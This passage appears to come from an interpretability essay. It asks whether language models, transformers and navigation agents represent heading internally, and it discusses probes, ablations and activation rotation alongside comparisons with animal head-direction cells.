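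This fits with the model often acting correctly on a mistaken map. However, when the goal lies diagonally across an open grid, two of the four moves are right, so many wrong moves would count as right even on an unrelated map. Testing the same moves against maps decoded from other games would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

The probe is another weak point. On grids of 11 by 11 squares, a nonlinear probe identified 75.7% of the squares and a linear one only 39.1%, so the nonlinear probe may have worked out some of the squares itself. Changing the activations at the tokens where the probe read the map, one layer at a time, had no effect on the model's moves. *Use and usability* (2026) raises a related problem. Researchers who count information as usable only if a linear decoder can extract it might describe the mistakes that even the best such decoder makes as misrepresentations.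 But a probe's mistake is also the model's mistake only if later layers read the activations in much the same way as the probe does.

A version for heading, also a proposal, would use consistent stories that have a correct answer. Researchers would decode the heading just before the question. In these language models the activations at one word can't depend on later words, so the decoded angle couldn't merely be the answer the model is about to give. Turns in steps of 15° give 24 possible headings. If the decoded heading and the answer were both wrong but unrelated, they would agree about once in 23 cases. With only four directions they would agree once in three, so a match would be much less informative.

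Some wrong answers will arise after the model has worked out the heading. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (2025) found that the most common mistake for five models was to be wrong by 180°. Some of its questions are about the direction of a lake or the sea, so a model could have the right heading and reverse the last step. Yang and colleagues found an attention head in Qwen2.5-VL-7B that makes the answer "unknown" more likely. Disabling it reduced the share of "unknown" answers from 65.8% to 40.7%.

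Correcting the internal heading should repair only the errors caused by a wrong heading. In a quarter of the Manhattan model's illegal moves, the signal for a wrong intersection had become stronger than the signal for the true one. Removing the wrong signal reduced the probability of an illegal move by 55% in these cases. This is good evidence that the model misrepresented its position, because removing the signal for a specific false position partly repaired the failure.

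### Turning the internal angle

A fly turns to undo a shift in its compass signal because it is trying to keep a course. A language model that only answers questions is not steering, so shifting its heading feature should shift the directions in its answers the same way.

Suppose a probe has found a plane in which heading θ lies at (cos θ, sin θ). To add 90°, researchers replace the coordinates (x, y) with (−y, x) and leave the rest of the activation vector unchanged. A heading of 270°, at (0, −1), becomes (1, 0), which is 0°. Adding the same vector to every heading would not work. Adding (1, 1) turns 270° into 0°, but it turns 90° into about 63° instead of 180°. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes a similar point about models that control robots, where the right direction to steer the activations generally depends on the current state.

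In the proposed test, the transformer would answer several questions about the same story. The traveller starts facing north and turns right three times, and a lake lies to the east. The tower and the sign are absent.

| Question | Answer at 270° | Answer after adding 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Which way are you facing? | West | North |
| Which compass direction is on your right? | North | East |
| Which compass direction is behind you? | East | South |
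| Where is the lake? | Behind you | On your right |

The three compass answers turn clockwise by 90°. The lake's direction relative to the traveller turns anticlockwise by the same amount, as it should when a person turns right. An intervention that only made the word "north" more likely could correctly change the first answer but not the others. In the story with the tower and the sign, adding 90° should also turn the compass answers by 90°, whichever cue set the heading.

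Smaller shifts would test whether the angle is continuous. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by interacting agents and replaced the model's internal estimate of an agent's state. Partial replacements led to intermediate predictions for at least some of the processes that generated the sequences. The weekday circle behaved differently in an early layer, where the output changed in steps. If heading behaved like the weekdays, a shift of 20° might change nothing, while one of 50° might move the answer to the next compass point.

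The closest completed experiment tested the Manhattan model's goal compass, a circular feature. The researchers set the compass to 16 directions in turn and let the model choose up to 12 moves. The taxi's overall course differed from the chosen direction by a median of 18.1°. When they removed the compass, the share of rides that reached a goal 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, although over 99% of the moves were still legal. Removing a random plane instead made no difference.

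This is strong evidence that the model uses the direction of the goal, but the model doesn't need a heading, because its moves are named by compass direction, such as "north" and "south-west". One proposal is to train the same kind of model on "left", "right" and "straight on". It would then need a heading to predict which turns are legal, and researchers could test for one with the same methods.

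Shifting a model's activations directly is convincing evidence that the model uses a feature only if researchers measure the effect on behaviour. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) moves activations along a probe's axis, checks whether the probe's reading changes, and presents this as its strongest causal evidence that the model uses the information. But the probe responds to that axis by construction, so its reading would change even if later layers ignored the axis. *STAGE* (2026) measures actions instead. In 100 examples, the researchers gave a robot-control model the activations from a prompt that named a different target, and the action moved toward the new target in only 37%. They describe the experiment as preliminary and do not conclude that the model ignores the information.

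### What transformers lack

Several of these experiments would be easier to run on a transformer than on an animal. Researchers can record every activation at every word. They can also change one word, rerun the text under otherwise identical conditions, and attribute any difference to that word. Knight's rats experienced the small conflicts before the large ones, but researchers can test each conflict on a fresh copy of a model that has not been exposed to the others. An ablation also lasts for only one run.

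A camera can record where a rat's head points, whether or not its head-direction cells are right. Researchers can't measure a story character's heading apart from the text, so they work out the correct heading from the same words that the model receives. Gurnee and colleagues note that a language model's only "sensory" input is a sequence of integers that stand for tokens. The model can still be wrong about the story, as a human reader can, but the claim would then be that it represents a character's heading in a story, which is narrower than the claim about rats. Harding sidesteps the wider question by fixing the task in advance and concentrating on properties of the text.

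Text also lacks continuous movement. A turning head passes through every angle between north and east, but the words "turn right" can change the heading in a story from one to the other without describing the angles between. Researchers therefore can't watch a bump of activity slide round a ring as it does in a mouse. The model may not need to maintain a heading, because it can recompute it at each word from all the earlier turns.

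Sleep has no good equivalent in a transformer, because a transformer computes nothing without input tokens. Researchers could instead give it random words, or stories that mention no directions, and see whether the heading features still vary together. This would remove information about heading, but the model would still be receiving input.

A transformer also has no evolved function. Training may provide a substitute, since it keeps the changes that improve performance, and Harding draws on an account in which learning can establish a function. However, a general language model was trained to predict words, and information about heading helped with that only occasionally. Harding also points out that such models go through several stages of training and perform tasks they weren't trained for. A purpose is easier to identify in the Manhattan model, which learned only from routes.

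### Models that act in an environment

A simulator measures an agent's heading independently by storing its exact direction at each step, and can turn the agent one degree at a time, which is close to continuous movement. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), researchers trained agents without vision to find their way through simulated buildings, then tested how well memory alone could guide them. The agents could often complete routes of up to 5 m. Because the simulator recorded the heading, the researchers could calculate the heading error at every step.

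Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, rewarded an agent for solving mazes and found internal states that varied with its movements. Disturbing the most informative dimensions of those states sharply worsened its navigation. This evidence has the same limits as evidence from lesions in rats. The agent was a recurrent network, which carries a state from step to step, not a transformer.

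*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) studies a transformer that learned to simulate video games. The game provides the ball's true position, which a linear probe recovered from the transformer's activations with an R² of about 0.84 in Breakout and 0.97 in Pong. Shifting the activations further along the probe's direction changed the model's predictions more. Although this tests position rather than heading, it shows that researchers can compare a transformer's activations with a quantity that exists outside its input.

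*RingNav* (2026) describes a small network that keeps track of a camera's heading. Its designers built the ring and its rotation into the network, so it is not evidence that training produces a ring. They tested it with a frozen camera and in near-darkness, and ran routes forward and backward for up to 100,000 steps to see how errors accumulated. Networks like this could help to check probes and ablations. If one of these methods can't identify heading in a network that has it by design, the method's failure to find heading in a language model is little evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

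Physical robots are harder to control, but their movement is undoubtedly real. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, altered internal features of two models that turn images and instructions into movements, changing the behaviour of one in simulation and of the other on a physical robot arm. A heading is of little use to an arm fixed to a table, so a robot that drives or walks would be a better subject.

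One proposal for running the homing task on a simulated agent is to train a transformer to search a dark arena and return to its starting point, rewarding it only for getting home. Researchers would decode its heading on the way out and use it to predict the homing error on each trip. On other trips, they would rotate the internal angle and check whether the agent misses by that amount. The reward would supply a purpose, and the starting point would give a reason to count any drift as an error.
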